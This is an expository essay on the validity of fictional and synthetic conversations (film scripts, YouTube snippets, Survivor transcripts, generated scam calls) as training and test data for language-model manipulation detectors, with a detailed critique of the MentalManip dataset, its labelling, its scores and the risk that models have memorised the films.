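# Fiction as data for teaching AI systems to recognise manipulation

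## What it means for fiction to be valid data

A manipulation detector is a program that labels whether someone in a conversation is manipulating someone else. Some detectors also name the tactic, such as feigning innocence or creating urgency. A bank might run one during a customer's phone call, or a messaging service might run one on chats with strangers. Most recent detectors are language models, and researchers either train them on labelled conversations or give them a conversation with a question about it. In both cases, researchers need conversations with known answers, if only to measure how often the detector is right.

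Many of those conversations are fictional and come from film scripts, text-adventure games, party games such as Werewolf, and phone calls that a language model made up. Whether lessons from them apply to real fraud, cult recruitment or abuse depends a good deal on what we mean by "apply".

### Why researchers use invented material

Manipulators seldom record themselves, and their victims often realise what happened only afterwards. Where recordings do exist, their holders usually cannot share them. The dataset in *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) came from a security company that could not share its customers' calls, so the company generated 1,115 synthetic conversations modelled on real fraud investigations. For *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025), researchers replied to scam messages and kept the scammers talking. This produced too little text to train on and raised privacy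 concerns, so they used the real messages mainly as seeds for invented ones. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) does include some real scam conversations, taken from public report sites, anti-fraud archives and forums where people bait scammers. But what people choose to post there is unlikely to be a fair sample of fraud.

Labelling is also expensive. *PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) began with 177,989 reports that members of the public had sent to the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. Many contained only a distressed summary or a single message, with no usable conversation. A language model picked out 25,402 candidates. Removing those with fewer than two rounds of exchange left 13,007, and cleaning left 11,573, about 6.5% of the original reports. The team judged that doing this by hand would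 have been "prohibitively slow and expensive". The remaining reports are victims' retellings rather than transcripts.

Scripts and games avoid most of these problems. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,000 labelled dialogues from film scripts and exposes no real victims. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) lists fourteen earlier datasets and studies of manipulation and persuasion, whose sources include film dialogue, reality television, courtroom transcripts, memes and a good deal of machine-written text.

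Besides being convenient, fiction covers a wide range of situations. Scripts depict marriages, offices, families and swindles, whereas a fraud archive covers only fraud. Other laboratories can obtain the same scripts and check the labels, which they cannot do with a bank's private calls. Writers often work from court cases, memoirs or their own lives, so an invented scene may preserve the structure of a real one. Philosophers also use fiction as a source of clear cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses Iago, who ruins Othello while posing as his friend, to test theories of what manipulation is.

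Constructed material is also common elsewhere in language model research. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests) for language models and found that 40.7% used constructed tasks at least in part, while fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. But this is a weak defence of using constructed material, since they treat much of this practice as a problem. In 12.3% of cases, the researchers had taken all their material from whatever datasets were readily available.

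### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation, but Anne Barnhill's, from 2014, is a useful starting point. She defines it as "directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions" so that they fall short of the ideals for such states, in ways that typically do not serve the person's interests or probably do not serve them in the case at hand. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion does if it does not suit the situation. Her definition builds on Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996), which describes a manipulator as pushing the victim's three "psychological levers", for belief, desire and emotion, to the wrong settings.

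For labelling conversations, manipulation can be defined more plainly as influencing someone's beliefs, feelings or choices for the manipulator's benefit, by means that bypass or exploit that person's judgement. This definition is based on the manipulator's gain, while Barnhill's is based on the victim's loss. In fraud the two usually occur together.

The neighbouring concepts are easiest to see in one case. Suppose Irving wants Tonya to lend him money.

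- Persuasion: he shows her honest accounts and lets her decide.
- Coercion: he threatens to burn down her shop. Her judgement works perfectly well, but he has made refusal too costly.
- Deception: he shows her forged accounts. Deception means intentionally causing or keeping a belief that the deceiver thinks false.
- Manipulation: he tells her, truthfully, how hurt he is that she hesitates, and keeps at it until she pays to be rid of the guilt.

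The forged accounts are also manipulation, because they exploit Tonya's judgement for Irving's gain. But manipulation and deception only partly overlap. The guilt trip contains no lie, and a friend who lies to keep a surprise party secret isn't manipulating anyone.

Other cases are borderline. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who takes a drug because the doctor has made it clear that refusal would upset her. They called this manipulation because it is neither reasoned argument nor force. A labeller who looks for a benefit to the manipulator might well fail to label it as manipulation.

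Disagreements of this kind affect how the data is labelled. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nagging and peer pressure are not hidden. Accounts like Barnhill's, on which manipulation leaves the victim with a faulty belief or feeling, have trouble with charm and emotional blackmail, which do not obviously do that. Some philosophers, including Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, doubt that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions will cover every case. Anyone who draws up a taxonomy, the fixed list of tactics from which labellers choose, has to take a side, so two careful teams could label the same scene differently.

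### Three questions about validity

Construct validity is how well a test measures the thing it is named after. If the manipulative characters in a film corpus also swear more than the others, a detector that reacts only to swearing would score well on that corpus, but its score would be a poor measure of its ability to recognise manipulation. External validity is how far a result found in one setting holds in the setting one cares about, such as a phone line or a marriage.

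Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat validity as a property of the inference that someone draws from a score, not of the dataset itself. This seems the right way to approach fiction. Nobody can say whether film dialogue is valid until somebody says what they want to conclude from it, and there are at least three candidates:

1. Does fiction contain the right tactics?
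2. Does a detector trained on fiction work on real cases?
3. Does a score on fiction predict a score on real cases?

Researchers can answer the question about tactics without a detector, by comparing stories with case records to see whether the stories cover what victims and investigators describe. This checks what Bean and colleagues call content validity, which is whether a test represents all the important aspects of what it measures.

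To answer the question about training, researchers need a cross-corpus test, in which they train a detector on one dataset and test it on another. Usually they test it on held-back scenes from the same films, and a good score then supports only the much narrower claim that the detector will do well on more scenes of the same sort. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are together sufficient for this: the test items are independent of the model, they are drawn independently from one distribution, and there are enough of them. With famous films, even the first condition is doubtful, because the scripts may have been in a language model's original training data.

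Predicting scores is a separate use of a corpus, which might be poor training material and still rank detectors in the right order. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a similar case with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that computer-vision researchers used for years as a benchmark. When another team rebuilt the collection by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. A ranking is enough for choosing between two detectors, but a bank deciding whether to switch one on needs the actual error rates.

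Rankings do not always carry over either. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran 23 language models on four well-known tests of common sense and on eight other tasks that should require the same ability. After allowing for model size and general ability, they found that the common-sense scores consistently predicted performance on only a few of the tasks. A test of social reasoning was not especially good at predicting performance on social tasks. Cleaned-up versions of the tests predicted no better than the originals, so labelling film scenes more carefully may not by itself make the scores more meaningful. The models had between 1 and 72 billion parameters, and some of the task sets were small, so the size of the effect may not carry over to manipulation, though the method would.

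### Five ways fiction can mislead

Fiction may differ from real life in which manipulation tactics appear and how often, how they are worded, how long each episode is, what the reader knows about motives, and how common manipulation is overall.

The mix of tactics depends heavily on the kind of story. In *Vishing-Tactics-Bench*, Lee, Sul and colleagues (2026) labelled every scammer utterance in 5,645 Chinese phone scams written by a language model. Attempts to extract personal information made up 31.5% of the utterances, and instructions to move money made up only 1.4%. However, 28.7% of the fake-kidnapping calls reached a demand for money, while 98.6% of the phishing calls reached a request for information. A screenwriter who chose kidnapping plots over phishing plots would therefore change the mix considerably. The percentages describe the model's output and may not match real crime.

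It is harder to establish whether the wording of fiction is realistic. Film lines have to be easy for actors to say and for audiences to follow the first time, while real talk is full of repetition and false starts. Machine-written dialogue has its own habits, and Sun and colleagues argue that it may miss the "diversity and messiness" of real scam reports. Bean and colleagues describe a similar problem in mathematics, where exams that forbid calculators use easy numbers, so a model's score on them does not predict how it will handle awkward ones. A detector trained on fiction could likewise learn to recognise polished threats but miss clumsy ones.

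The length of a scene also affects whether it is valid data. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) describes coercive control, a central form of partner violence, as a sustained pattern of surveillance, isolation and rule-setting. A request to share a phone's location may be innocent the first time but not the hundredth, after weeks of punishment for refusing. Scams also develop over time, which is why Sun and colleagues divide each one into initial contact, engagement and termination. A short scene cut from a film can lose the part that made the behaviour manipulative. It can also pack months of pressure into a two-minute quarrel that no real couple would have.

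Audiences usually know more than victims do. In *Othello*, Iago tells the audience his plans but hides them from Othello. A labeller who has seen the play will mark Iago's friendly remarks as manipulative, and may be right, but the evidence lies outside the conversation. Real data can have the same fault. People who report a scam already know that it was one, and the two language models that labelled the calls for Lee and colleagues were given each call in full. A detector on a live call has only the conversation so far. *Incremental Risk Assessment of Progressive Elder Financial Scams* (2026) allows for this by labelling risk turn by turn, though its 640 dialogues are synthetic.

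The last mismatch is prevalence, the share of all conversations that are manipulative. Manipulation is overrepresented in fiction because drama needs conflict, and in datasets because their builders look for it. Lee and colleagues' forecasting test is the extreme case, since it assumes that every call is already known to be a scam. In ordinary life the share must be far lower. A harm that affects many people can still occur in few conversations. Partner violence affects about one in four women who have ever had a partner, according to figures in *Same violence, different answer*, but most of what any couple says to each other is about everyday matters such as dinner, money and the children.

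### How researchers score a detector

Prevalence matters so much because of how the usual scores work. They all start from ground truth, the answer the scorer treats as correct.

- Recall is the share of manipulative items that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are manipulative.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, here manipulative and harmless.

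F1 can make a useless detector look better than it is. If half the items in a corpus are manipulative, a program that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of one half, so its F1 on the manipulative class is two thirds. Its F1 on the harmless class is zero, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is one third.

Ground truth normally comes from people, who do not always agree. Kappa measures how far labellers agree beyond chance: (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). It is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. High agreement does not prove that the labels are right. The two language models that labelled Lee and colleagues' calls had a kappa of 0.94, while two people who relabelled about a tenth of the test calls had a kappa of only 0.69. The higher kappa could mean that the models labelled more carefully than the people,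 or that they had the same labelling habits.

The effect of prevalence on precision follows from simple counting. Let r be recall, f the false positive rate and p the prevalence. Out of N conversations, p·N are manipulative, and the detector flags r·p·N of them. The other (1−p)·N are harmless, and it wrongly flags f·(1−p)·N of those. Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags, and N cancels:

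precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1−p))

Equivalently, the odds that a flag is correct are (r/f) × (p/(1−p)). The first factor depends on how well the detector separates the two kinds of conversation, and the second depends only on how common manipulation is where the detector is used. On a corpus that is half manipulative, the second factor is 1 and has no effect. On a bank's phone line, where nearly every call is harmless, it is tiny, and most alarms can be false even when r is high and f is low. Precision and F1 from a film corpus therefore cannot transfer directly to the bank. Recall and the false positive rate might, provided the detector responds to real speech as it does to scripts.

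## MentalManip, a set of 4,000 labelled dialogues from film scripts

Wang and colleagues built MentalManip at Dartmouth College and presented it in August 2024. They wanted to know whether language models could recognise manipulation between two people. Although the conversations in the dataset are scenes from films, the researchers had a practical use in mind. In Dartmouth's *Can Large Language Models Identify Manipulative Language?*, Wang points out that private conversations are moving to messaging apps and hopes that a trained model could warn victims early.

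### The film scripts

The scenes come from the Cornell Movie Dialogs Corpus, which Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011) assembled for *Chameleons in imagined conversations*, a study of verbal imitation rather than manipulation. People in conversation unconsciously echo each other's use of small words such as articles and prepositions, perhaps because it wins approval. Screenwriters get no approval from their characters, so if film characters echo each other too, the habit must be part of how writers think conversation sounds.

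To find out, they downloaded scripts from websites, matched them to the film database IMDb and removed duplicates, which left 617 films. They then extracted 220,579 exchanges between pairs of characters who had at least five exchanges with each other. An exchange is one line and the reply to it, so one conversation can contain several.

The characters did echo each other, in all nine families of small words. Twitter users echoed each other more strongly, but generally most in the same families. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to use film dialogue in place of real conversation. But most screenwriters haven't heard of this habit, so they have no reason to exaggerate it, whereas they write manipulation deliberately and for effect. Film lines also have to advance the plot and get laughs, and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee warned that film dialogues "are not truthful representations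 of real-life conversations".

### How the team chose the dialogues

Manipulation is sparse even in films, so Wang and colleagues filtered the corpus before anyone labelled it.

One filter was a list of 175 key phrases. The team searched Google for "phrases manipulative people use" and similar wording, and collected examples from the advice websites that came up. They simplified the phrases and merged those that were nearly the same. The list includes "you are too sensitive", "know your place" and "I do not remember". A dialogue passed if any sentence contained enough of a phrase's words, from all of them for the shortest phrases to 70% for phrases of more than ten words. This filter selected 1,406 dialogues.

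The other filter started with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. The team used it to flag manipulative dialogues across the whole corpus, then checked by hand 1,378 of those it flagged and agreed that 464 were manipulative. They used all 1,378 to train BERT, a much smaller language model, to tell manipulation from general nastiness. Running BERT on everything GPT-4 Turbo had flagged produced 3,739 dialogues.

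After removing duplicates and broken fragments, the team had 4,876 candidates. They replaced the speakers' names with "Person1" and "Person2", reworded some lines to make them easier to read, and softened profanity to spare the labellers.

Seventeen college students labelled the dialogues, with three assigned to each. All were native or fluent speakers of English, and fourteen were women. They decided whether the dialogue contained manipulation and, if it did, chose up to three techniques. They also said whether there was a victim, and chose up to two vulnerabilities the manipulator had exploited. A quality review then cut the set to 4,000 dialogues.

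The dataset comes in two versions. The majority version has all 4,000 dialogues, each with the label that at least two of the three labellers chose. The consensus version has only the 2,915 dialogues where all three agreed on whether there was manipulation. Of these, 2,016 are labelled manipulative and 899 are not. Both versions have about 2.3 manipulative dialogues for every non-manipulative one.

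### Two in three of GPT-4's flags were wrong

Of the 1,378 dialogues, 464 (34%) passed the hand check. If the team had accepted GPT-4's flags as labels, about two-thirds of the "manipulative" labels would have been wrong by their own standards. The team noticed that the model tended to flag swearing and other general toxicity as manipulation.

The figure also shows how much precision depends on how common manipulation is in the data. When the team later tested GPT-4 Turbo on the finished consensus set, 79% of its flags were correct. But the filters had already removed most of the ordinary conversation, and a program that flagged every dialogue would have been right 68% of the time. The 79% is therefore a poor guide to how the model performs on whole film scripts, let alone on real messages.

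The hand check covered only dialogues that GPT-4 had flagged. How much manipulation it missed in the rest of the corpus is unknown.

### The techniques and vulnerabilities

The taxonomy draws on George Simon's *In Sheep's Clothing*, a popular psychology book for readers who have to deal with manipulative people. The team adapted it with advice from a psychology expert and comments from the labellers. It has eleven techniques:

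- Denial: denying wrongdoing, or pretending to be confused by the complaint.
- Evasion: ignoring the matter or answering vaguely.
- Feigning innocence: implying that any harm was an accident.
- Rationalisation: making excuses for bad behaviour.
- Playing the victim: seeking sympathy, often to distract from one's own misconduct.
- Playing the servant: presenting self-interest as service to a noble cause.
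- Shaming or belittlement: using sarcasm and put-downs to make someone feel inferior.
- Intimidation: making veiled threats.
- Brandishing anger: using rage to shock someone into submission.
- Accusation: telling the victim that they are selfish, uncaring or at fault.
- Persuasion or seduction: using charm, emotional appeal or logical reasoning to lower someone's defences.

The five vulnerabilities are naivety, dependency on the manipulator, low self-esteem, over-responsibility (taking the blame for what the manipulator does) and over-intellectualisation (assuming there must be a good reason for hurtful behaviour).

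Much of this list describes quarrels between people who know each other, and it has no category for false urgency, which matters in fraud. The list is also broader than the previous section's definition of manipulation. Wang and colleagues define mental manipulation as using language to influence, alter or control someone's "psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit". This doesn't require bypassing or exploiting that person's judgement. Read literally, the definition could cover Irving showing Tonya honest accounts to get his loan, especially as "logical reasoning" is on the list. A veiled threat to burn down her shop would count as intimidation, though it is really coercion.

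The labellers had instructions and a tutorial, but when the team tested models on detection, it asked only whether the dialogue contained "elements of mental manipulation" and gave no definition. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore come from applying a different definition from the labellers'.

Labels for techniques are less complete than labels for manipulation itself. The team kept a technique label only if at least two labellers had chosen it, which left 664 of the 2,818 manipulative dialogues in the majority version without one. Only 731 have a vulnerability label.

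### How far the labellers agreed

Kappa for the basic question of whether a dialogue is manipulative was 0.596, which the team calls moderate. Pairs of labellers typically gave the same answer a little over 80% of the time. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, because roughly 70% of the final labels are "yes", and two people who said yes at random at that rate would agree 58% of the time. In the finished dataset, the three labellers disagreed on 1,085 dialogues, more than a quarter of the total.

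The labellers' comments are at least as informative as the kappa. Some reported that long sessions made them see manipulation everywhere. If this happened to all three, they would agree with each other and still be wrong. They also found scenes in which the characters manipulated each other, which made it hard to say who the victim was. Some labellers recognised the films, among them *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, whose main character is a con man and murderer.

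### The 2024 results

The team randomly split the dialogues in each version into 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. They tested GPT-4 Turbo and two models from Meta: Llama-2, a chatbot, and RoBERTa, a small model that needs training for each task. The consensus test set had 399 manipulative dialogues and 184 harmless ones. The table's first row and false positive rates are calculated from the published counts and scores.

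| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that flags everything | 100% | 100% | 68% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, no examples | 68% | 40% | 66% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, three examples | 79% | 42% | 72% | 0.68 |
| Llama-2-13B, no examples | nearly 100% | 96% | 70% | 0.45 |
| RoBERTa, trained on MentalManip | 90% | 53% | 77% | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-13B, trained on MentalManip | 84% | 38% | 77% | 0.73 |

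These models are now several generations old, so their results are mainly useful for understanding the dataset. An accuracy of 77% is only nine points better than flagging every dialogue, and GPT-4 Turbo without examples did slightly worse than that baseline. Even the best detector wrongly flagged more than a third of the harmless dialogues. In a separate test on all 899 harmless dialogues in the consensus version, GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312, and the smaller of two Llama-2 models flagged all but four.

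Naming the technique was even harder, with a best F1 score of 0.49 pooled over all eleven techniques. When GPT-4 Turbo was given no examples and labelled a dialogue as "playing the victim", the label was correct about 6% of the time.

The team also trained Llama-2-13B and RoBERTa on seven existing datasets about toxic language and mental health, to see whether these could replace MentalManip. They barely helped. Llama-2-13B scored between 69% and 73%, compared with 70% without any extra training, and did best after training on Reddit posts about stress. RoBERTa never beat the program that flags everything, and it flagged nothing after training on hateful comments about news articles.

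This failure counts in the dataset's favour, because a detector of rudeness or distress should have done well if the labels merely tracked those things. The team also ran an emotion classifier over the dialogues and found a similar mix of emotions in the manipulative and harmless ones, with joy and anger the most common in both. A detector is therefore unlikely to score well just by reacting to anger. The softened profanity may have helped by removing one obvious cue.

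### Manipulation that is easy to spot

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the dialogues are all in English and between two people, that script language may not match natural speech, and that seventeen students can't represent the general population. They suggest adding real conversations. But their filters create a problem that would remain even if film dialogue were realistic.

A dialogue could enter the dataset only if it contained a stock phrase from an advice website or if both GPT-4 and BERT flagged it. The dataset therefore leaves out manipulation that uses none of those phrases and that GPT-4 missed. Iago's friendly remarks to Othello might well have failed both tests. So recall on MentalManip measures how much fairly conspicuous manipulation a model detects. GPT-4 Turbo's recall is especially suspect because it had already flagged most of the candidate dialogues.

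The harmless dialogues also had to pass a filter, so they are unusual too. They resemble manipulation and are full of insults and suspicious phrases, so a detector might raise far fewer false alarms on everyday conversation. The filters have probably made the manipulative dialogues too easy to classify and the harmless ones too hard, so a detector's recall and false positive rate on MentalManip are unlikely to hold for real conversations.

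The obvious remedy is to label a random sample of the dialogues that the filters rejected. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) did this for ReaMent, a later dataset of unscripted speech.

### A few lines from a two-hour film

The dialogues average 6.5 utterances, or about three for each person. A dialogue this short can show an insult or a threat, but rarely a pattern of behaviour.

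Whether a dialogue looks manipulative can depend heavily on the rest of the film. In one of the paper's examples, a boy tells a frightened girl that she is beautiful and has nothing to worry about. The labeller marked this as persuasion or seduction that exploits naivety, with a confidence of 4 out of 5. From these lines alone, the boy could be sincere. But the girl calls him Telly, the name of a serial seducer in the film *Kids* (1995), and anyone who recognises him will know he isn't. The label may well be correct, but it is hard to tell whether the labeller based it on the excerpt or on the film.

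The example also shows that replacing the speakers' names did not remove every name. The boy's lines begin with "Person1", but the girl's still contain "Telly".

The random split adds to the difficulty. The consensus version has 2,915 dialogues from at most 617 films, or nearly five per film on average, so the training set will often contain other scenes from the same film as a test scene. A model could learn a little about particular characters or a particular writer's style, which wouldn't help it with anyone else's conversations. Keeping all the scenes from a film on the same side of the split would prevent this.

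### Films that models have memorised

A language model's earlier training data may also have included text from or about the films. Every film in the corpus dates from 2011 or earlier, so scripts, subtitles and plot summaries have had plenty of time to spread across the web. If the model recognises a scene and associates a character with villainy, it can answer "manipulative" for reasons that have little to do with the dialogue, and its score would then partly measure its knowledge of cinema.

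Film dialogue is in the training data of many models. Nieman Lab's *Thousands of documentaries are fueling AI models* (2025) reports an investigation by *The Atlantic*, which found that Apple, Meta, Anthropic and others had trained models on subtitles from a collection of more than 138,000 films and television episodes. For *REFRAMED* (2026), researchers searched one model's training text for lines of film dialogue. They found exact matches up to 17 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and noticeably fewer matches in a set that contained newer films.

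Models don't memorise all of their training data, though. Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, took short passages from 571 works of fiction, blanked out a character's name in each and asked GPT-4 to supply it. The passages contained no other names, and a human who tried the task without outside help got none right. GPT-4 was right for 98% of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% of those from the first Harry Potter novel, but only about 3% of those from bestsellers overall. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found a similar pattern in tests of 14 downloadable models on 200 books. Most models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few, including *1984*, almost entirely. If films are like novels, the problem will mostly affect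 the famous ones.

The experiment most relevant to MentalManip is in Jiang and Ferraro's *Beyond Math* (2024). They gave models dialogue from popular television series and asked who was speaking. The speakers were labelled only P0, P1 and so on, but names inside the lines remained, as "Telly" does in MentalManip. GPT-4o identified 78.2% of the speakers. When Jiang and Ferraro replaced the main characters' names with names from a different culture, this fell to 32.0%. Three human readers found that the new names had not made any question unanswerable, so the model was probably relying on memory.

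How much this would affect detecting manipulation depends on what the task resembles. GPT-4o's F1 for finding mentions of the culprit in the crime series *CSI* also fell sharply, from 50.1% to 32.9%, but the score for judging a character's personality from a passage in a novel fell only from 56% to 52%. The effect on recognising manipulation is probably somewhere in between, since the task depends partly on who the villain is and partly on what he says. Jiang and Ferraro also found that neutral placeholders disrupted a model's memory of the source less than foreign names did, so "Person1" and "Person2" offer only weak protection. However, their series included *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*, which are better known than most of the 617 films, and they accept that this may have exaggerated the effect.

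The best evidence suggests that prior knowledge of films helps models modestly. In *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films*, Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2026) wrote four-choice questions about 61 old Hollywood films and gave three leading models only the title and year. The models answered between 39% and 41% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, but a model reading MentalManip isn't given even the title.

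Memorised film scripts cannot have helped GPT-4 Turbo much in 2024, because it did worse than a program that flags every dialogue as manipulative. Memorisation is a bigger concern for newer models with better scores, because the score alone doesn't show where the improvement came from. These models may even have been trained on the labels, which have been public on GitHub since 2024.

Researchers can check whether a model remembers a text from its training. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play, ran five memory tests on every story with each of six models, and kept a story only if no model showed evidence of remembering it. *As the Story Unfolds* (2026) tested models on 102 clips from four films released after the models' training had ended. An easier check for MentalManip would be to ask a model to name the film each dialogue comes from, then compare its scores on dialogues from films it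 recognises with its scores on the rest.

### Asking about intentions first

Later researchers have tried to get better results on the same dialogues. Ma, Na and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting*, noticed that for every harmless dialogue GPT-4 wrongly flagged, it missed about two manipulative ones. They had the model read the whole dialogue and summarise what each person was trying to achieve. Then they gave it the dialogue again with the two summaries and asked whether there was manipulation.

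The test used a 30% sample of the consensus version, about 876 dialogues. Missed cases fell from 187 to 130, false alarms rose from 96 to 110, and accuracy rose from 67.7% to 72.6%. Accuracy was 70.3% when the model was asked to reason step by step without the summaries. To check the summaries, two people identified the manipulator in 50 manipulative dialogues, because MentalManip doesn't record which character it is. They agreed on 74% before discussing the rest, and the model's summaries identified the right person in 82%.

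Ma and colleagues consider the extra false alarms acceptable because early detection matters so much. The trade-off looks good on their sample, with 57 fewer misses for 14 more false alarms, but about 69% of that sample is manipulative. If only 1% of conversations were manipulative, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, then out of 10,000 conversations the new method would catch about 9 more of the 100 manipulative ones and raise about 510 more false alarms. Whether the rates would stay the same is unknown, since Ma and colleagues tested their method only on MentalManip, which they say was the only dataset available.

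## Unscripted speech as a check on film dialogue

Results on MentalManip's film dialogue matter beyond film only if detectors respond to ordinary speech much as they respond to scripts. Three later datasets of conversations from web videos, a reality show and courtrooms could help check this. However, none is quite as close to ordinary speech as its source suggests, and nobody seems to have run the most useful test.

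### How scripts differ from talk

People who talk without a script repeat themselves, make false starts, interrupt each other and are often vague. They say "that thing" or "sort of", either because the listener knows what they mean or because they haven't worked it out yet. Screenwriters cut most of this to keep the plot moving.

In *Television Dialogue* (2009), the linguist Paulo Quaglio compared transcripts of the sitcom *Friends* with recordings of American conversation. The two shared many basic grammatical features, but the sitcom was more emotional and informal and contained less vague language. The similarity fits Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee's finding that film characters echo each other's small words much as real people do. Writers seem to get the mechanics of conversation roughly right but exaggerate the emotion.

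For a manipulation detector, the emotion in dialogue probably matters more than the mechanics of speech. A detector trained on heated film scenes might miss someone who applies pressure calmly. It might also raise false alarms over vague answers. MentalManip treats a vague answer as a possible sign of evasion, which is reasonable for a script because the writer probably made the answer vague on purpose. In ordinary conversation, vague answers are very common and are mostly not evasive.

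A script with tidy alternating turns also shows few interruptions. This matters because someone who never lets their partner finish a sentence may be controlling them.

### How real the datasets are

ReaMent is the largest of the three datasets, with 5,000 dialogues. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* describes ReaMent's sources as unscripted interactions in public web videos, with hesitations, interruptions and unfinished expressions. The text comes from YTD-18M, a collection of 18 million snippets from YouTube. Han, Hessel and colleagues (2023) built it in *CHAMPAGNE* to train a model that could chat about visual input.

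Some of ReaMent is probably scripted, because Han and colleagues did not set out to collect unscripted speech. They give "movies or interviews" as examples of the conversations they wanted. They kept videos that were in English, showed some visual variety and had recognisable objects in their thumbnails, and none of these filters would remove a film clip or a comedy sketch.

The dialogues don't entirely preserve the speakers' original wording either. YouTube's automatic transcripts don't show who is speaking, so Han and colleagues had GPT-3 rewrite 40,000 of them as dialogues, then trained a smaller model on the results to convert the rest. This process was automatic, although the ReaMent team calls the collection "manually curated". Crowdworkers who rated 500 of the finished dialogues for Han and colleagues judged about a tenth of them unnatural.

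In one of ReaMent's own examples, the software has evidently mixed up the speakers. One speaker asks whether this would be a good time to visit. Two turns later the same speaker needs "a couple minutes to spruce up", which is what the host would say, and the other person, apparently the host, promises to explain on arrival. The labellers called this dialogue harmless, but in a manipulative one the same mistake could swap the manipulator and the victim. The exchange could also easily come from a sitcom, so it may be scripted.

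Han and colleagues also removed snippets that an automatic tool scored as abusive, hateful or sexually explicit. This was sensible for training a chatbot, but it may have removed some of the cruellest real conversations. The remaining dialogues average 80 words and fewer than four turns, so labellers have even less context in ReaMent than in MentalManip.

The unscripted dataset has one clear advantage over the film data, which is that its training and test dialogues should seldom share a speaker. The team drew its candidates at random from millions of snippets, whereas MentalManip has about five scenes per film, so the same characters could appear in both training and test dialogues.

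Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-PERCEPT*, took the 220 dialogues in MultiManip from fan transcripts of *Survivor*, a television competition in which contestants vote each other out. The contestants are real people with real reasons to manipulate each other, but they have all agreed to play a game in which manipulation is expected, which makes them rather different from a fraudster's victims. The broadcaster also chose which conversations to show.

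Khanna and colleagues then used a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, for a second round of selection. They gave it sections of transcript and told it to extract exchanges that showed a particular technique, each with three participants who all spoke more than once. Real conversation doesn't always fit that pattern, so the model might have added a line or two to meet the requirement. The team describe removing irrelevant material by hand, but don't mention checking each line against the transcript. In one dialogue they use as an example of manipulation, one of the three people counted as participants is evidently the presenter, who explains when contestants may play an immunity idol.

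LegalCon contains 1,063 courtroom conversations, typically around 1,000 words long. For *CLAIM*, Sheshanarayana, Magar and colleagues (2025) took many of them from an archive of US Supreme Court transcripts. These are genuine, but they mostly show lawyers arguing points of law before experienced judges. Other conversations come from television programmes such as *Paternity Court* and *The People's Court*, which the researchers acknowledge are staged. Neither source is much like a private conversation in which one person gradually wears another down.

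### Labels that follow the film dataset

ReaMent's text is independent of MentalManip, but its labels are much less so. The team started with 102,000 random snippets and, like Wang and colleagues, used a language model and a list of key phrases to find the manipulative ones. The phrases and the rules for how closely a sentence had to match them came from MentalManip. An appendix lists fourteen phrases, including "watch your step", which in web videos may well be a literal warning more often than a threat.

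The team added a random sample of snippets that neither filter had flagged, bringing the total to 9,401 dialogues for people to label. It doesn't report how many of the random snippets were manipulative, which would have shown how much the filters miss.

The ReaMent team also used MentalManip to choose its labellers. Applicants had to label 100 dialogues from MentalManip's consensus version and match the existing answers at least 85% of the time, and twelve students passed. They worked in groups of three, using MentalManip's definition. After discarding low-quality labels, the team had 3,417 manipulative dialogues and 1,583 harmless ones, so 68% of ReaMent is manipulative, compared with 70% of MentalManip. The similarity is little evidence of how common manipulation is in films or on YouTube, since both teams had searched for it in much the same way.

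Using the same standard makes sense for testing whether unscripted language is harder for a detector, because the language should change while the idea of manipulation stays fixed. Otherwise, a lower score might only mean that the new labellers had different opinions. But the same choice means ReaMent cannot be used to check whether MentalManip's labels were right. If the Dartmouth students tended to mistake rudeness for manipulation, the qualifying test would have favoured people who made the same mistake.

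Even after this selection, ReaMent's labellers agreed less than MentalManip's. Their kappa was 0.52, compared with 0.596 for MentalManip, and all three labellers gave the same answer for 67% of the dialogues, compared with 73%. This may be because short, garbled snippets are harder to judge.

Khanna and colleagues reused MentalManip's eleven techniques, with almost the same definitions. Their five labellers had a kappa of 0.429, but this measures agreement on a choice among the eleven techniques and "non-manipulative", so it isn't comparable with the kappas for a yes-or-no question.

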